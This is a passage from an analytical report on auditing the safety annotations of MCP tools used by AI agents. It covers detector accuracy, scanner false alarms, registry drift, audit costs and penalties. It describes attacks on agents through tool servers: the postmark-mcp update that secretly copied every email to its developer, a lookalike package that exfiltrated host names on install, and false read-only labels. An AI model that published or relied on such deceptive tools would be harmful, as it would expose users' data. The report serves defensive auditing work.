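People can't read the code of every tool, so an audit scheme would depend on software to find the suspicious ones. DCIChecker has the best published results. Shi and colleagues had people examine 400 tools, half of which DCIChecker had judged consistent with their descriptions and half inconsistent. Of the 200 tools it flagged, 192 were inconsistent, a precision of 96%. It missed five among the other 200, so it found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools, a recall of 97%.

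The precision should hold for the whole study, but the recall doesn't, because half of the sample consisted of flagged tools. In the full study, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools and passed 15,123. If 5 out of every 200 passes were wrong, it missed about 378 inconsistent tools. If 96% of the flags were right, it found about 1,831. Its recall was therefore closer to

1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%.

Because the estimate is based on only five misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about two thirds to just over nine tenths. The correction also raises the estimated share of tools with inaccurate descriptions from the 11.2% that the program flagged to about 13%.

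The same sample exaggerates DCIChecker's lead over other programs. The next best program found only 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools, but 192 of the 197 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them. A fairer test used 280 tools with mismatches that the researchers had deliberately introduced. DCIChecker found 263 of these, and the next best program found 112. DCIChecker also found 39 of the 40 undeclared changes to stored data or settings, the kind of error most relevant to read-only labels. Real mismatches may be harder to find than the ones introduced for this test.

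The AI model's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked only to confirm that description and code matched, the model found 47% of the mismatches in the sample of 400. When asked only to look for a mismatch, it found them all, but 21% of the mismatches it reported were false. DCIChecker combines both questions, and an auditor of annotations should do the same.

Security scanners are much less reliable. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns and checked 294 of the findings by hand. Of those, 56% were real problems. Precision was 93% for packages that didn't fix the versions of their dependencies, but 17% for code that might run an attacker's commands. Pattern matching works well for problems visible in one line of code, but badly for those that depend on what the program later does with a value.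 False read-only labels will often be hard to detect this way, since a search function that looks harmless may pass its input to another function that writes data.

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, so the ratings give little help in choosing between servers. Manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts, and the scanners often disagreed with each other. Scanners can also miss real attacks. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan detected only 4 of 120 deliberately malicious servers the researchers had built.

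AI reviewers produce false alarms too. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 servers, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept only 438 for people to review. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better. But none of these studies measured how well a program detects false annotations, so auditors would have to test their own software first.

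### Changes after the audit

Even a correct audit can soon be out of date. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, package or remote address. The first change typically came on the day the server was published. About 40.6% had at least one silent change, such as a rewritten description while every identifier stayed the same. These included 370 servers that kept their name but moved their remote service to a different internet address.

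Most of these changes were probably routine. Kraishan couldn't tell whether any had made an annotation false, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions for any version. An author can therefore add a delete option to `search_notes`, and the registry won't show it. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Silent changes may therefore give auditors an easy warning sign, even if they didn't cause the flaws.

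The registry looks more stable in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which followed it for 89 days. About 75% of entries never changed in that time, and only about 12% changed within 30 days. Kraishan's 51.1% differs less from this than it seems to, because it leaves out servers with a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up only 21% of the registry.

Bharti tested whether an auditor could save money by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 27% of the existing servers that changed next, and nearly half of all the servers that changed were new ones with no history. Bharti instead recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. For tools, the hash would have to cover the tool list and the code as well as the registry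 entry.

The package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the company Postmark, shows how much one update can change. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. The Hacker News (2025) gives its release date as September 17, 2025. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

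The package was new, although Koi's account suggests a long record of good behavior. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to September 15, two days before the harmful version. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept forwarding their users' email.

The update to version 1.0.16 didn't make any annotation false. Before and after the change, the email tool wasn't read-only, added messages rather than deleting them, and dealt with outside parties. An audit of the four labels alone would have passed the new version. A hash would have shown that the earlier audit no longer applied, and a test email could have revealed the extra recipient.

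Some malicious packages act before the agent calls any tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes one that imitated the name of the official PostgreSQL server and sent out the computer's name as soon as someone installed it. Auditors therefore need to run the installation in the sandbox too.

### What the directories check now

OpenAI defines a read-only tool as one that only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside the conversation. A developer reports in *MCP submission blocked* that OpenAI's submission form makes developers set every hint except `idempotentHint` to true or false for each tool. OpenAI's rules from April 2026 also required a detailed justification for each setting.

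OpenAI's reviewers check whether labels are accurate as well as present. In the post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quoted a rejection message in which OpenAI wrote that some annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". In the same message, OpenAI required the developer's name to match a verified identity, which makes it harder for someone to return under a new name.

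Anthropic requires annotations, reviews each submission against a published checklist, and tells authors to test every tool beforehand. The Anthropic directory terms also require publishers to guarantee that their software follows the directory's policy, so Anthropic could treat missing annotations as a breach of contract. But a review before listing can't prevent the owner of a remote server from changing it afterward.

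The official registry checks who controls a name. According to Bharti, each name belongs to a GitHub account or a verified internet domain. A stranger couldn't have listed postmark-mcp under Postmark's domain, but could have listed it under a personal GitHub account. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't check their annotations.

Existing government standards place more of the responsibility on the organization that runs the agent. Metere points to Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The catalog calls for organizations to give software only the access it needs and to keep a record of access decisions. An organization can't meet either requirement by trusting a tool author's labels.

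### A possible audit scheme

To save effort, an audit could check only the labels that make a host less cautious: `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false`. Tool authors have little reason to add false warnings, so the labels that warn of risk can be left unchecked.

Auditors would first need to measure how often safe labels are wrong. Suppose they test 300 safe labels at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditors could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. If their tests catch only 83% of false labels, the limit rises to 1.2%.

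An audit of 300 safe labels would probably find some errors. If the true error rate matched the rough 6% estimate from the registry census, a perfect test would find about 18 false labels, giving a plausible range of about 4% to 9% for the true rate. That range would still be a better estimate than any available now. Each label should come from a different server, because server authors tend to repeat their mistakes, and auditors should give more weight to servers with many tools. The result would apply to safe labels as a group and wouldn't show that any particular tool was harmless.

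The companies that make hosts are the best candidates to pay for audits, because reliable labels would let them show fewer prompts. Many server authors couldn't pay. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, and its author may earn nothing from it. Anthropic has also promised that listing in its directory will always be free. Host makers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their number of users. As in the Gujarat experiment, the fund would assign auditors at random, pay them the same whatever they found, and have someone else repeat a fifth of their checks. Host makers shouldn't choose the auditors, because some of these companies also publish servers.

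Authors who change their tools unusually often could pay for the re-audits. One server in Kraishan's census had published 1,159 versions. Security fixes should be exempt from the fee, because authors might otherwise delay them.

**Penalties.** Removing a server achieves little if its publisher can return the next day under another name. One remedy is for hosts to ignore a new publisher's safe labels during a waiting period, which makes an established name worth keeping. Suppose the wait is a year, and a false label typically lasts three months before an audit. A publisher who gets caught has gained three months of fewer prompts but loses that benefit for the next twelve. By the deterrence condition for a publisher who keeps the gain, lying brings no net benefit if the chance of detection is at least 3/12, or 25%.

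Screening the code of every tool would easily catch 25% of false annotations every three months if the software detects them about as well as DCIChecker detects false descriptions. For remote tools with hidden code, tests from outside might catch only half of the false annotations, so auditors would have to test half of those tools every three months to reach 25%.

A year is a long time for honest newcomers to wait, so the fund could let them leave a deposit instead, which they would lose if they published a false label and failed to correct it. Many false labels will be honest mistakes, and it seems fair to forgive a publisher's first one. This would normally let a publisher lie once under each new name without penalty, but a lie gains nothing during the waiting period. These measures would not deter a thief who needs only one successful call.

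Afsar counted a net increase of about 195 servers a day. Servers in Afsar's sample averaged 14 tools each, which implies about 2,800 new tools a day. Spending 15 minutes on each tool would take nearly 700 hours a day, or almost 90 people working full time.

Software would greatly reduce this work. In the registry census, excluding its largest publisher, about a third of tools carry a safe label. If a program flagged 11% of those, as DCIChecker did with descriptions, people would have about 110 new tools a day to review. Existing servers also change. In Bharti's data, about 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, which would be roughly 350 of the 24,135 servers that Afsar counted in August. Screening their tools in the same way would add about 200 a day. Reviewing both groups would take about 75 hours of work a day, or ten people.

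The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the estimate excludes the cost of running the tests. Many changes to registry entries won't affect the tools, which would reduce the work. Even several times this cost would be modest for the companies that make the most popular hosts.

Getting access to the software is a bigger obstacle than cost. By Afsar's counts, remote-only servers made up about 65% of the registry's growth between July and August. On an average day, only about 65 of the 195 new servers would come as packages an auditor can install. If those packages resemble Afsar's random sample, about half would start without repairs or passwords. Even after Chen and colleagues used AI agents to fix servers that wouldn't run, only about 37,000 of 64,611 worked.

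Auditors should start with the most widely used tools, where an error would affect the most people, and add a random sample of the rest so that no tool author can count on avoiding an audit. Popularity is not a reason to trust a tool, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of security findings.

If hosts deny write permission to tools on the user's computer that are labeled read-only, auditors will have more time for remote tools that handle valuable data. To support a safe label on a remote tool, they would need either an independent record of changes to the data or permission from the company running the tool to inspect its code and logs. If the company refuses, hosts can keep treating its labels as unaudited.
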